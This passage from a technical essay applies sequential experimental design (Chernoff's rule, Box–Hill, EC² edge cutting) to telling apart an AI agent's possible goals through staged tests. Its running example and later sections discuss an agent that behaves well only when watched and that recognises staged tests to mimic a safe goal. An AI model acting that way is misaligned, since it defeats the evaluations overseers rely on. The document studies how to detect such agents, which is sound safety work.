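In the separate 2010 toxicology study, the researchers simulated experiments with 60 rats to test whether a max-min design gives more precise estimates than the standard design. The standard design placed six rats at each of ten doses, and the max-min design used four doses. For the estimates that distinguish the models, the max-min design had the lower variance in 23 of 24 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of three or more, and the variances were practically equal in the remaining one.

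All these efficiencies depend on the parameter values assumed for the true model. *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2013) compares two common models of enzyme reactions and drug responses. In that comparison, a design based on the wrong value of one parameter had an efficiency below 15% for part of the range of another parameter.

They suggest maximising the minimum efficiency over a set of plausible parameter values. This is the same criterion, with parameter values in place of rival models. For example, suppose an experimenter wants to tell a quadratic curve from a constant for x between −1 and 1, and knows only that the ratio of the linear to the quadratic coefficient is between −1 and 1. Placing 31.25% of the observations at each end and 37.5% in the middle guarantees an efficiency of at least 64%.

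### Equal efficiency and unequal evidence

In the running example, the efficiencies for goal 1 against goals 2, 3 and 4 are a, b and c, the shares of runs given to tests A, B and C. The smallest of these three efficiencies is largest when each test gets a third of the runs. The efficiency is then about 34% for goals 2 and 3, about 34% for goals 3 and 4, and 67% for goals 2 and 4.

The weighted sum of the rates of change is π₁₂ − 1/3 in test A, π₁₃ − 1/3 in test B and π₁₄ − 1/3 in test C. All three sums are zero when π₁₂, π₁₃ and π₁₄ are each one third, which proves that the design is optimal. The pair of goals 2 and 4 has zero weight and the highest efficiency of any pair.

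Rescaling therefore reduces test B's share from 97% to 33%. But the result is an equal split, which the observer could have chosen without calculation. With m tests and fixed predictions, an equal split gives every separable pair an efficiency of at least 1/m, because each pair's best test gets 1/m of the runs. The running example is the worst case for the criterion, since three pairs each depend on a different test. If some tests separated several pairs well, the optimal design could raise the lowest efficiency above 1/m.

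The design also leaves the pairs with very different amounts of evidence. With 100 runs, each test gets about 33. If goal 1 is true, tests A and C each provide about 58 nats of evidence on average, which turns even odds into about 10²⁵ to 1 against goals 2 and 4. Test B provides only 1.2 nats, or odds of about 3.4 to 1 against goal 3. All three pairs have the same efficiency because each needs three times as many runs as it would with its own best design. Reaching average odds of 100 to 1 still takes about 8 runs in total for goal 1 against goal 2, and about 380 for goal 1 against goal 3.

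Maximising the smallest raw score has nearly the opposite effect. With 100 runs, the best whole-number design has 96 runs of test B and two each of A and C, which gives average odds of about 34 to 1 against each of goal 1's rivals. The averages for tests A and C are less dependable. If the agent has goal 1, there is an 18% chance that it takes the coin in exactly one of the two runs of test A, which leaves the odds between goals 1 and 2 unchanged. The equal split avoids this risk, but it uses far more runs of tests A and C than are needed to settle the question.

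Efficiency also does not show when a pair is too hard to be worth testing. Suppose an agent with goal 3 took the coin in test B with probability 0.89 instead of 0.8. The observer would then need about 8,800 runs of test B to reach average odds of 100 to 1 between goals 1 and 3. The criterion would still assign a third of the runs to that test, but 33 runs would change even odds to only about 1.02 to 1. An observer should therefore calculate the expected evidence for each pair, as well as its efficiency, before accepting a design.

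If two goals make identical predictions in every test, their best possible score is zero and their efficiency is 0/0, which is undefined. As with raw scores, the observer has to deal with such a pair before choosing a design. Dropping the pair can change the design abruptly. As the difference between goals 1 and 3 shrinks, test B still gets a third of the runs, but once the difference is exactly zero and the observer drops the pair, test B gets none.

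When predictions are estimated, two goals with identical predictions can appear to differ. Suppose the observer estimates the chance of taking the coin under each goal from 1,000 simulated runs, and the true chance is 0.9 for both. The two estimates will typically differ by about 0.01 because of random variation. The calculated efficiency is then well defined, and the criterion may assign many runs to detecting a difference that does not exist. Before calculating efficiencies, the observer should check that the largest difference between each pair's predictions is clearly greater than the error in the estimates.

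## Choosing tests one at a time: Chernoff's rule and Box–Hill compared

In the running example, the fixed max-min design puts 97% of the runs in test B, even if the agent is heading for the right-hand end and a few runs of test A would have shown this. An observer who chooses each test after seeing the previous results, as with the Box–Hill criterion, can avoid this waste. Herman Chernoff published a sequential max-min rule in 1959, in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (reprinted in 1992).

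Researchers now call the general problem active sequential hypothesis testing. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) describes the aim as minimising the expected number of observations while keeping the answer reliable enough.

### Chernoff's rule step by step

At every stage, the observer assumes that the current favourite is true and looks for the tests that would best prove it:

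1. Find the leading hypothesis i, under which the results so far are most probable.
2. Choose the shares w(x) that maximise the smallest value of Σ w(x) · KL_x(i, j) over all the rivals j, where KL_x(i, j) is the divergence in test x.
3. Draw the next test at random, with probabilities equal to these shares.
4. Run the test and update the likelihood of every hypothesis.
5. Stop and accept the leader if its likelihood is at least 1/c times that of every rival. Otherwise, return to step 1.

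The number c is the cost of one run relative to the cost of a wrong decision, so a smaller c means a stricter threshold. Step 2 is the linear programme for the fixed max-min design, restricted to the pairs that include the leader. The next table gives its solutions for the running example, with a threshold of 100 to 1. The last column is ln 100 divided by the smallest divergence.

| Leading goal | Test A | Test B | Test C | Smallest divergence (nats per run) | Runs to reach 100 to 1 |
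|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 96% | 2% | 0.0352 | 131 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.758 | 3 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.0444 | 104 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.758 | 3 |

While goal 2, 3 or 4 leads, the observer runs only the test that singles it out. With goal 1 leading, the best mix makes the three divergences equal, as in the fixed design, and the 131 runs are the sum of what the three contrasts need separately: 2.6 runs of test A, 125.5 of test B and 2.6 of test C. (The earlier total of 132 rounded each number up.)

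### What the rule guarantees

Let I(i) be the smallest divergence under the best mix when hypothesis i leads. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes I(i) as the value of a zero-sum game, as in the fixed design. Therefore, whatever tests the observer chooses, the evidence against at least one rival grows by at most I(i) per run on average, and reaching ln(1/c) nats against every rival takes at least about ln(1/c) / I(i) runs.

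Chernoff proved that the rule reaches this limit as c approaches zero. Its expected total cost, counting both the runs and the risk of a wrong decision, approaches c · ln(1/c) / I(i), whichever hypothesis is true. Any procedure that does substantially better under one hypothesis has a cost of a larger order of magnitude under another. Chernoff called this asymptotic optimality, though Meeter and colleagues thought "asymptotically admissible" might be a better term.

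The original proof assumes that the lists of hypotheses and tests are finite, that predictions are precise, and that each test separates every pair of hypotheses to some degree. Albert (1961) extended the result to infinite lists of hypotheses in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

The guarantee has little bearing on small experiments. In a later review, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) conceded that the rule relies as much on a leader based on a few observations as on one based on many. The proof also neglects costs of order c because they are small compared with c · ln(1/c), but when c is 1/100, c · ln(1/c) is only 4.6 times c.

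### The wait for a rarely used test

The rule compares only likelihoods, not priors, so all four goals in the running example are tied before the first run. Suppose the observer breaks ties in favour of the goal with the higher prior. Goal 1 then leads, and each run has a 2% chance of being test C. If goal 1 keeps the lead, the first run of test C comes after about 50 runs on average. It comes later if goal 3 takes the lead, because every run then uses test B. One missed coin on the first run of test B puts goal 3 ahead until the agent has taken six coins.

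An agent with goal 4 behaves exactly like one with goal 1 in tests A and B, so the observer can't tell the two goals apart until test C is used. With a budget of 30 runs, the chance that test C is never used is at least 54%. If it is used, an agent with goal 4 will probably miss the coin. Goal 4 then usually becomes the leading hypothesis, all later runs use test C, and two more misses bring the odds against goal 1 to 729 to 1.

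The wait for test A is just as long when the agent has goal 2, although that goal's prior is 0.39. The Box–Hill criterion starts with test A and reaches test C on the third run if the agent takes the first two coins. Breaking ties at random would also shorten the wait under Chernoff's rule, since goal 4 would have a one in four chance of leading before the first run.

Chernoff's rule does prevent the observer from accepting goal 1 too early. Each coin in test C multiplies the odds against goal 4 by only 9, so reaching 100 to 1 takes at least three runs of that test. The same is true of test A. When tests A and C each have a 2% chance of being drawn on each run, it takes nearly 200 runs on average to draw both three times, so the true average length of the experiment is well above 131 runs. The formula's relative error becomes small only as the threshold rises.

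### Meeter, Pirie and Blot's comparison

Meeter and colleagues simulated both rules on three problems in their 1968 report, which they published as a paper in 1970. They gave all the hypotheses equal priors, so the simulations did not test how either rule treats an improbable one.

The first problem was to find the odd coin among k coins. Tossing the leading coin provides evidence against every rival hypothesis, while tossing any other coin provides evidence only against the hypothesis that the tossed coin is the odd one. If tossing another coin provides more than k − 1 times as much evidence against its hypothesis as tossing the leading coin does, Chernoff's rule is to toss one of the other coins at random, whereas the Box–Hill rule is still to toss the leading coin if k is three or more.

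For one set of three coins, the asymptotic theory predicted that Box–Hill would be 80% as efficient as Chernoff's rule. But in 100 simulations of each, with a threshold of 99 to 1, Box–Hill averaged 140 tosses and Chernoff's rule averaged 201. Chernoff's rule also varied more, taking from 28 to 614 tosses, compared with 95 to 322 for Box–Hill.

Meeter and colleagues then modified Chernoff's rule so that the observer tosses the coin of the most likely rival instead of choosing at random. The average fell to 115 tosses. In the long run, each of the other coins still gets about the same share of the tosses, but each toss now tests the rival that is most likely at that point.

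The second problem was to match three normal populations to three known means, which can be done in six ways. The table gives the average number of observations for some of the cases, with the coin problem for comparison.

| Problem | Chernoff's rule | Box–Hill | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd coin among three | 201 | 140 | 115 |
| Three means, one gap four times the other | 188 | 156 | 153 |
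| Three means, equal gaps | 266 | 230 | Not tried |
| Three means, equal gaps, harder version | 1,084 | 918 | Not tried |

When the gaps were unequal, several mixes of tests tied for the largest minimum divergence. The first version of Chernoff's rule used an extreme mix from among them. The modified version chose one that balanced the evidence against two other rivals, and it did about as well as Box–Hill. The max-min criterion alone can therefore leave a choice among tied mixes that matters when observations are limited.

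Neither rule was faster because it made more mistakes. All 1,000 coin simulations ended with the right coin, and about 1% of the simulations with normal populations (46 of 4,246) ended with the wrong order, as expected with a threshold of 99 to 1.

The third problem was harder because the hypotheses had free parameters. The data came from an exponential curve, and the rival models included polynomials that could closely approximate it. After 20 initial observations, Chernoff's rule chose the wrong model in 3 to 8 of every 100 simulations, depending on the settings, and Box–Hill in 0 to 5. Raising the threshold from 99:1 to 9,999:1 did not reliably reduce the errors. Under Chernoff's rule, errors rose from 7 to 8 per 100 in one version and fell from 5 to 3 in another, in which the experimenter discarded models as soon as they fitted badly. A likelihood threshold therefore did not control the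 error rate when the models' parameters were estimated from a small sample.

Meeter and colleagues concluded that Box–Hill did well because it does not commit the experimenter to one strategy until a hypothesis is clearly ahead. They also noted that it has no known optimality property and can perform poorly. They suggested first finding the most promising hypotheses, then switching to a max-min rule. In his review, Chernoff accepts that the max-min rule can concentrate on uninformative experiments at the start, but adds that Box–Hill is asymptotically optimal only in special symmetric problems.

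The running example is a favourable case for Box–Hill. If goal 1 is true, each run targets the rival with the largest remaining score, so the evidence against all three rivals eventually grows at the same rate. The long-run shares are then 2%, 96% and 2%, as under Chernoff's rule, but Box–Hill avoids that rule's long wait at the start.

### Replacing the random draw

The modified coin rule also works for the running example. The observer finds the leading goal and its most likely rival, then runs the test that best separates them. If ties go to the goal with the higher prior and the agent takes every coin, the first three runs are tests A, B and C. If goal 1 is true, reaching 100 to 1 against every rival takes about 135 runs on average. Replacing the random draw brings the average close to the theoretical 131.

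Chernoff described essentially this rule in 1959, along with a case where it is not asymptotically optimal. *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2019) gives a numerical example of the same problem. A system is either safe or has an anomaly in one of two places. Sensors A and B each detect one anomaly and provide no evidence about the other. Sensors C and D are each slightly worse at detecting one anomaly but also provide some evidence about the other. If the system is safe, a reading from sensor A provides 0.081 nats of evidence against the anomaly it detects, while a reading from sensor C provides 0.078 nats against that anomaly and 0.034 against the other.

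An observer who considers only the most likely rival always chooses A or B. Alternating between them gives an average of 0.041 nats per reading against each anomaly, while alternating between C and D gives 0.056. Choosing the test that looks better at each step therefore takes about 38% more readings in the long run.

Kartik and colleagues avoid this by restricting the choice to the tests in Chernoff's max-min mix. At each step, the observer picks whichever of these tests works best against the rivals in their current proportions, with no random draw. They prove that this rule is asymptotically optimal when the number of runs is fixed and the observer may answer "inconclusive". Optimal here means minimizing the chance of wrongly declaring one particular hypothesis, such as "the system is safe", while keeping a high chance of declaring it when it is true.

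They also simulated a version with only sensors A and B. Each sensor signals with probability 0.6 if there is an anomaly near it and 0.4 otherwise. After 500 readings, choosing the sensor for the likelier anomaly reduced the chance of wrongly declaring the system safe by a factor of about 20 (13 decibels) compared with choosing a sensor at random. As the number of readings grows, the error probability falls at the same exponential rate under both methods. Choosing at random does worse at 500 readings because chance can leave one anomaly with too few readings or with misleading ones.

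When the observer must name a hypothesis after a fixed number of runs, adapting the tests to the results can improve the error exponent. Nitinawarat and colleagues consider an event in one of three locations, each with a sensor. Suppose each sensor signals with probability 0.1 if the event is at its location and 0.9 otherwise. Under the best fixed design, the chance of error after N readings falls roughly like exp(−0.34N). If the observer always reads the sensor at the currently most likely location, the chance of error falls at least as fast as exp(−0.445N), so the same reliability takes about 23% fewer readings.

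### Forced exploration

Chernoff's condition that every test separate every pair is strong. The running example violates it, since test A cannot separate goals 1, 3 and 4 from one another. Nitinawarat and colleagues explain why the proof needs the condition. The mix of tests depends on which hypothesis leads, but not on how certain the observer is about it. If the leading hypothesis is wrong, that mix may be poor at revealing the error. The condition ensures that every run provides some evidence against a wrong leading hypothesis.

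They replace the condition with occasional forced draws. After runs 1, a, a², a³ and so on, rounded up, for some number a greater than 1, the observer picks the next test at random with equal probabilities. All the other runs follow Chernoff's rule. The forced draws' share of the runs shrinks to zero, so they do not change the long-run cost. Each pair then needs only one test that separates it.

In the running example with a = 2, the forced draws fall on runs 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17 of the first 30. They raise the chance of running test C at least once from at most 46% to at least 87%. The proof requires a value of a close to 1, which would force more draws.

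Nitinawarat and colleagues also adapt the stopping rule so that the observer can set a separate limit on the chance of wrongly declaring each hypothesis. This version does use the priors. If the limit for goal 1 is 1%, the likelihood ratio in favour of goal 1 must reach 117 against goal 2, 30 against goal 3 and 3 against goal 4. The last threshold is low because goal 4 is improbable and so contributes little to the total chance of error. A single coin in test C is enough to reach it.

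Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use a separate first phase instead of forced draws. The observer begins with tests that separate all the pairs, and switches to Chernoff's rule only when one hypothesis is probable enough. This method is close to what Meeter and colleagues suggested, and it too is asymptotically optimal without Chernoff's condition. It helps with goal 4 only if the first phase uses test C often enough. An equal split would give test C a third of the runs, but the max-min mix over all pairs would again give it about 2%.

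Naghshvar and Javidi mainly criticize Chernoff's theory for covering ever stricter thresholds but not ever longer lists of hypotheses. The coin simulations had already shown the effect of adding hypotheses. When a toss of the leading coin was the best choice, Chernoff's formula predicted about 920 tosses for any number of coins. The simulated averages were 1,518 for three coins, 2,713 for six and 6,060 for twelve, because most of the extra tosses went into finding the odd coin in the first place. Choosing coins at random was still far worse, averaging 24,206 tosses for twelve coins.

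Naghshvar and Javidi measure the rate of this first part of the work as the logarithm of the number of hypotheses divided by the expected number of observations. As the number of hypotheses grows, the proofs for Chernoff's rule guarantee only a rate of zero. Under a further technical condition, another of their policies guarantees a positive rate, so the expected number of observations needs to grow only in proportion to that logarithm.

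### Tests with different costs

Chernoff's basic rule treats all runs as equally expensive. If costs differ, in his review he recommends considering information per unit of cost. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, show that the right quantity is the mix's average information divided by its average cost. Dividing each test's information by its cost and then averaging can give a much worse mix. In their simulations, using the ratio of averages reduced the mean cost by up to 50% compared with Chernoff's original rule, and by up to 90% compared with averaging the separate ratios.

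Suppose a run of test C costs ten times as much as a run of A or B, because people have to stage a convincing absence. With goal 1 leading, the correct calculation leaves the mix at 2% A, 96% B and 2% C, since the observer still needs the same evidence from each test. By the formula, reaching the 100 to 1 threshold costs as much as about 154 runs of test B. Averaging the separate ratios makes each run of test C appear less informative, so the max-min step raises its share to 17%. The total cost rises to that of about 390 runs of test B, mostly for runs of test C beyond what the threshold requires.

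## Grouping goals that call for the same decision

When goal 1 is true, Chernoff's rule needs 131 runs, about 126 of which serve to tell goal 1 from goal 3. Those runs are useful only if the observer would treat an agent with goal 1 differently from an agent with goal 3. The observer would treat them the same if the agent will meet no round yellow objects except coins.

Even when the difference between two goals matters, it may not justify more testing. Suppose the agent will meet other round yellow objects, and tests A and C have already ruled out goals 2 and 4. Goal 3 then has a probability of about one sixth. The observer needs about 91 more runs on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 for or against goal 3. Those runs are worthwhile only if deploying an agent with goal 3 would do more damage than the cost of about 550 runs.

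If the observer would deploy an agent with either goal 1 or goal 3, those two goals form one class, and goals 2 and 4 each form their own. The max-min design for pairs from different classes then splits the runs evenly between tests A and C. Reaching average odds of 100 to 1 takes 2.6 runs of each test, which rounds up to 3 of each, or 6 in total, compared with 131 to tell every pair of goals apart. It makes no difference whether the agent has goal 1 or goal 3, since with either goal it has a 0.9 chance of taking the coin in both tests.

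Six runs is a slightly optimistic estimate. Each miss cancels a coin, so the observer needs three more coins than misses in each test, which takes 7.5 runs on average across the two tests. With exactly three runs of each test, the odds pass 100 to 1 against both rivals only if the agent takes all six coins, and the probability of that is 53%.

### Cutting the edges between classes

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, call the task of finding the right class "equivalence class determination". Their algorithm, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), first assumes that each hypothesis predicts a definite outcome for every test. It works as follows:

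1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, with a weight equal to the product of their prior probabilities.
2. For each test, calculate the expected weight of the edges that its outcome would cut. An outcome cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
3. Run the test that cuts the most weight per unit of cost.
4. Repeat until no edges remain, so that all the surviving hypotheses are in one class.

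The weights are the same products of probabilities as in the Box–Hill criterion, but pairs within a class get no edge.

A noise-free version of the running example shows the effect. Suppose an agent always takes the coin where its chance of doing so was 0.9 and never takes it where the chance was 0.1, and an agent with goal 3 always goes for the decoy in test B. The table gives the expected weight each test cuts.

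| Test | First run | Second run, after a coin in test A | Same second run if goals 1 and 3 are separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coin moved | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| B: yellow decoy | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| C: apparently unobserved | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

With goals 1 and 3 grouped, the observer runs test A, then test C, and stops. Without the grouping, the observer runs the decoy second and checks for goal 4 later.

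Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times that of the best possible plan, where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. In the running example, p_min is 0.01, so the factor is 10.2. If the least probable hypothesis had a prior of one in a million, the factor would be 28.6. The proof relies on diminishing returns. The expected weight that a test cuts never increases as results come in, so an observer who takes the best test at each step has an expected cost within this factor of the best plan's.

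Expected information about the class does not have this property, and choosing tests by it can take far more tests than necessary. Golovin and colleagues construct a family of cases in which all the classes are equally likely and each contains two versions of a hypothesis. One test reveals the version. Each of the other useful tests reveals one binary digit of the class's number, but in a code that the observer can read only after learning the version. With 1,024 classes, these 11 tests are enough to find the class. But none of them gives any information about the class if it is done first, so choosing each test for its immediate information leads to checking the classes one by one, which takes more than 500 tests on average. The EC² guarantee limits the average to 179.

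For noisy outcomes, Golovin and colleagues treat every possible pattern of results as a separate hypothesis. They put two patterns in the same class if the same decision would have the lowest expected loss after all the tests. The observer can then stop as soon as the remaining tests could not change the decision. Because the number of patterns grows quickly, with more than a billion for 30 yes-or-no tests, Golovin and colleagues also propose a fast approximation called EffECXtive. It picks the test that most increases the expected sum of the squared probabilities.

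In the running example with the original chances, this approximation also starts with test A when applied to classes. It gives test C three times the score of test B if goals 1 and 3 share a class, and a lower score than test B if they do not.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise may leave some edges uncut even after every test, so the observer must accept some probability of error. In the running example, the threshold of 100 to 1 determines how much error the observer accepts.

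Golovin and colleagues tested the approximation on four economic theories of how people choose between gambles. Each test offered a choice between two lotteries that could pay −10, 0 or 10 dollars. In 1,000 simulations with known parameters, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more often than expected information did. Three other rules, including one that minimised the expected loss one step ahead, did worse than choosing tests at random. When the theories' parameters were uncertain, expected information did marginally better than EffECXtive. The researchers then gave 11 people 30 tests each. Expected value best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and the remaining theories one each.

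### Decisions that suit overlapping sets of goals

More than one decision can be acceptable for the same goal. Suppose the observer can either deploy the agent under constant supervision or send it back for retraining. Supervised deployment is acceptable for goals 1, 3 and 4, since an agent with goal 4 behaves well while someone watches. Retraining is acceptable for goals 2 and 4. Goal 4 belongs to both classes, so the observer can decide using test A alone. If goal 4 were assigned to only one class, the observer might also have to run test C.

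*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) defines a decision region as the set of hypotheses for which a decision succeeds. The observer stops testing when a single region contains all the remaining hypotheses, so no tests are needed if one decision suits every hypothesis from the start.

Edges between pairs of hypotheses are not enough when regions overlap. For example, with three hypotheses and three decisions, each decision might suit a different pair of hypotheses. Every pair then has a decision in common, so there are no edges to cut, yet no decision suits all three hypotheses. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hyperedges, which link k hypotheses at a time, and choose the test expected to cut the most hyperedge weight. A suitable k is one more than the largest number of regions that any hypothesis belongs to. The expected number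 of tests is then at most (k · ln(1/p_min) + 1) times the minimum. When the regions do not overlap, k is 2 and the bound is the same as for EC².

In one experiment, the program looked for a film a user would like by repeatedly asking which of two films was closer to what they had in mind. Each of the 1,682 films belonged to two of eight groups, and any film from a suitable group was acceptable. Hyperedge cutting needed 6.7 questions on average. A version of EC² that randomly assigned each film to one of its groups needed 8 with the same stopping rule. Choosing questions by their immediate value to the decision took 10.3. With 12 groups and four memberships per film, the averages fell to 5.3, 6.4 and 8.8, respectively.

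The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, in which a simulated robot had to locate a button by touch before pressing it. Hyperedge cutting beat EC² there but did no better than immediate value, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. Hyperedge cutting also becomes slow to compute when regions overlap heavily, and it assumes noise-free tests.

### Goals that no test can separate

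Some pairs of goals score zero under every design. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons. The two reward functions may describe the same incentives, in which case no environment could separate them, or the environments tried so far may have been the wrong ones.

Rescaling a reward is an example of the first kind. Another is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Shaping replaces R with

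R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Every course of action from that state therefore gains or loses the same total, and the best one stays the best. If Φ is minus the distance to the coin, for instance, the new reward includes a bonus for progress towards the coin. It looks like a different goal but produces the same optimal behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling can change the best behaviour in some environment.

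An observer can safely merge such rewards, and sometimes should even when tests can separate them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that shaping also leaves behaviour unchanged for an agent that makes mistakes according to the usual exponential formula. Rescaling does change it, because higher stakes make mistakes rarer. If an agent takes the coin with probability 0.9 in a two-way choice, doubling its rewards raises this to 0.988. The squared difference is 0.008, nearly as large as the one between goals 1 and 3 in test B, although the agent still wants the same thing. The original and doubled rewards therefore belong in one class unless the rate of mistakes matters for the decision.

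New environments can resolve the second kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the current state, and an experimenter who can choose where each action leads. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at once, which halves the list of candidates for the best state each time. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 1,024 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, this takes about 30 environments. It determines the reward up to rescaling and an added constant.

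Few experimenters have so much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. With the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random.

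These results assume an agent that behaves optimally. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list further assumptions, including that the agent observes its whole environment and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

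Langosco and colleagues needed levels with a passable end wall to distinguish "reach the right-hand end" from "reach the wall at the right-hand end". An observer who merges these two goals without such a level is guessing about the agent, whereas merging a reward with its shaped version requires no such guess.

### Ignoring small differences

A simpler approach is to set a tolerance and ignore every pair of goals whose predictions differ by less than that amount in all the tests. In the running example, any tolerance between 0.1 and 0.8 drops the pair of goals 1 and 3 and keeps the other pairs, so the design is again half A and half C. The observer doesn't have to work out what each goal would lead to in use.

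But a tolerance does not divide goals into classes. Suppose the chance of an outcome in the same test ranges across nine goals from 0.9 down to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.15, each goal is indistinguishable from its neighbours, although the first and last differ by 0.8. The observer can drop the neighbouring pairs from the max-min criterion, but merging each pair would put all nine goals in one class.

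The size of a difference in a test is also a poor guide to its importance. If test C were unavailable, goals 1 and 4 would predict the same behavior in the remaining tests, and even the smallest tolerance would drop the pair. The observer would then treat an agent that behaves well only when watched as equivalent to one that simply wants the coin.

### When goals agree in tests and diverge in use

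*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much two such agents can differ. It describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its current patients. The observer wants to use the system for new patients, who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the observed behaviour. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, so the system would choose the second. Under the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%, so it would choose the first.

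They also prove when past behaviour can rule out an action in a new environment, which depends largely on how often the new conditions occurred in the old one. If the observer knows only that something will change, past behaviour cannot rule out any action. The two versions of the medical system have the same goal and differ only in their beliefs, so a goal hypothesis may have to include the agent's beliefs to predict behaviour after deployment.

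Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Wherever the outcome probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average under the new probabilities. Suppose an action leads to outcome x or y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 11 for x and −9 for y, so the agent makes the same choices under both. If deployment raises the probability of y to 90%, the first average stays at 1 but the second falls to −7. A tighter tolerance does not help, because the two rewards already agree exactly in the tests.

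*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies rewards that fit the data closely but not perfectly. It proves that a sufficiently small expected error guarantees good results even in the worst case. However, a reward whose error looks low can still lead to behaviour far from the best, mainly because optimising it takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

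Grouping goals by their consequences answers this objection. The observer merges goals 1 and 3 because no other round yellow objects will be present. If there were going to be others, the observer would have to separate the two goals, even if their predictions in test B differed by only 0.01. Likewise, goals 1 and 4 stay in different classes even if every available test gives the same result for both. The observer can then tell from their score of zero that a test is missing. Skalse and colleagues state the general condition that the data are sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose.

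This reply has limits. To assign goals to classes, the observer must predict what each goal would lead to after deployment, and tests can check those predictions only in situations the observer can stage. The classes also depend on the planned use. If the owner later moves the agent to a warehouse full of yellow balls, goals 1 and 3 no longer belong in the same class, and the six runs of tests A and C have left the odds between them at 5 to 1, the same as before any test.

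The agent may also be able to recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if behaviour can depend on signs of being evaluated, a finite set of tests can only narrow the hypotheses to a set that agree under evaluation. Those hypotheses may predict different behaviour outside evaluation, and telling them apart requires information beyond the agent's behaviour.

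Suppose an agent with goal 4 recognizes that test C is staged nine times out of ten, and in those cases takes the coin with probability 0.9, as an agent with goal 1 would. Its overall chance of taking the coin rises from 0.1 to 0.82, and the observer needs about 184 runs of test C, instead of 3, to reach average odds of 100 to 1 for goal 1. Goals 1 and 4 are then even harder to tell apart than goals 1 and 3, but the observer cannot merge them because only one of the two agents is safe to leave alone. If the agent always recognized the staging, no number of runs would distinguish the two goals. The observer would have to examine the agent's internal workings or choose a decision that is acceptable for both goals, such as constant supervision.

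## Giving improbable but dangerous goals their share of the tests

Keeping goals 1 and 4 in separate classes does not ensure that the observer tests for goal 4. When a criterion weights pairs by their prior probabilities, a goal with a prior of 1% has little influence on the design. The observer can give more weight to pairs that include this goal, reserve some runs for them, or choose the tests that lead to the best decision about the agent.

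### Weighting pairs by the cost of confusion

One correction is to multiply each pair's weight by the penalty for mistaking one goal for the other. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) note that this penalty can differ for every combination of true and declared hypothesis. If the pair score must be symmetric, the observer can add the penalties for the two possible mistakes.

Suppose that confusions involving goal 4 cost L times as much as any others. Leaving out the common factor of 0.64, the prior-weighted squared differences are:

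- Test A: 0.234 + 0.0039L
- Test C: 0.006L + 0.0039L

Both tests separate goals 2 and 4 equally well, so that pair adds the same term, 0.0039L, to each score and doesn't affect which is higher. The tests tie when 0.234 = 0.006L, which gives L = 39. Without weighting (L = 1), test A scores 24 times as high as test C, but raising L to 24 is not enough to reverse the order because it also raises test A's score.

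Under a fixed linear average with L at 38, the best design puts every run in test A and leaves goal 4 untested. Raising L to 40 moves every run to test C, and the observer then cannot tell goal 1 from goal 2, which has a prior of 39%.

Multiplying the pair scores instead of adding them removes the jump. With the same products of priors and costs as exponents, test C gets about 2% of the runs when L is 1, 18% when L is 10 and 46% when L is 39. Updating the probabilities after each run also helps. When L is 100, an observer who applies the linear criterion one run at a time starts with test C. If the agent takes the coin each time, the observer runs test A next and then test C again. With updating, the cost mainly affects the order of the tests.

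### Reserving runs with a floor

Instead of searching for the right weight, the observer can state how much evidence a pair must get. A constrained design maximises one criterion while keeping others above set floors:

maximise Φ₀(w) subject to Φ_i(w) ≥ c_i for each named criterion i

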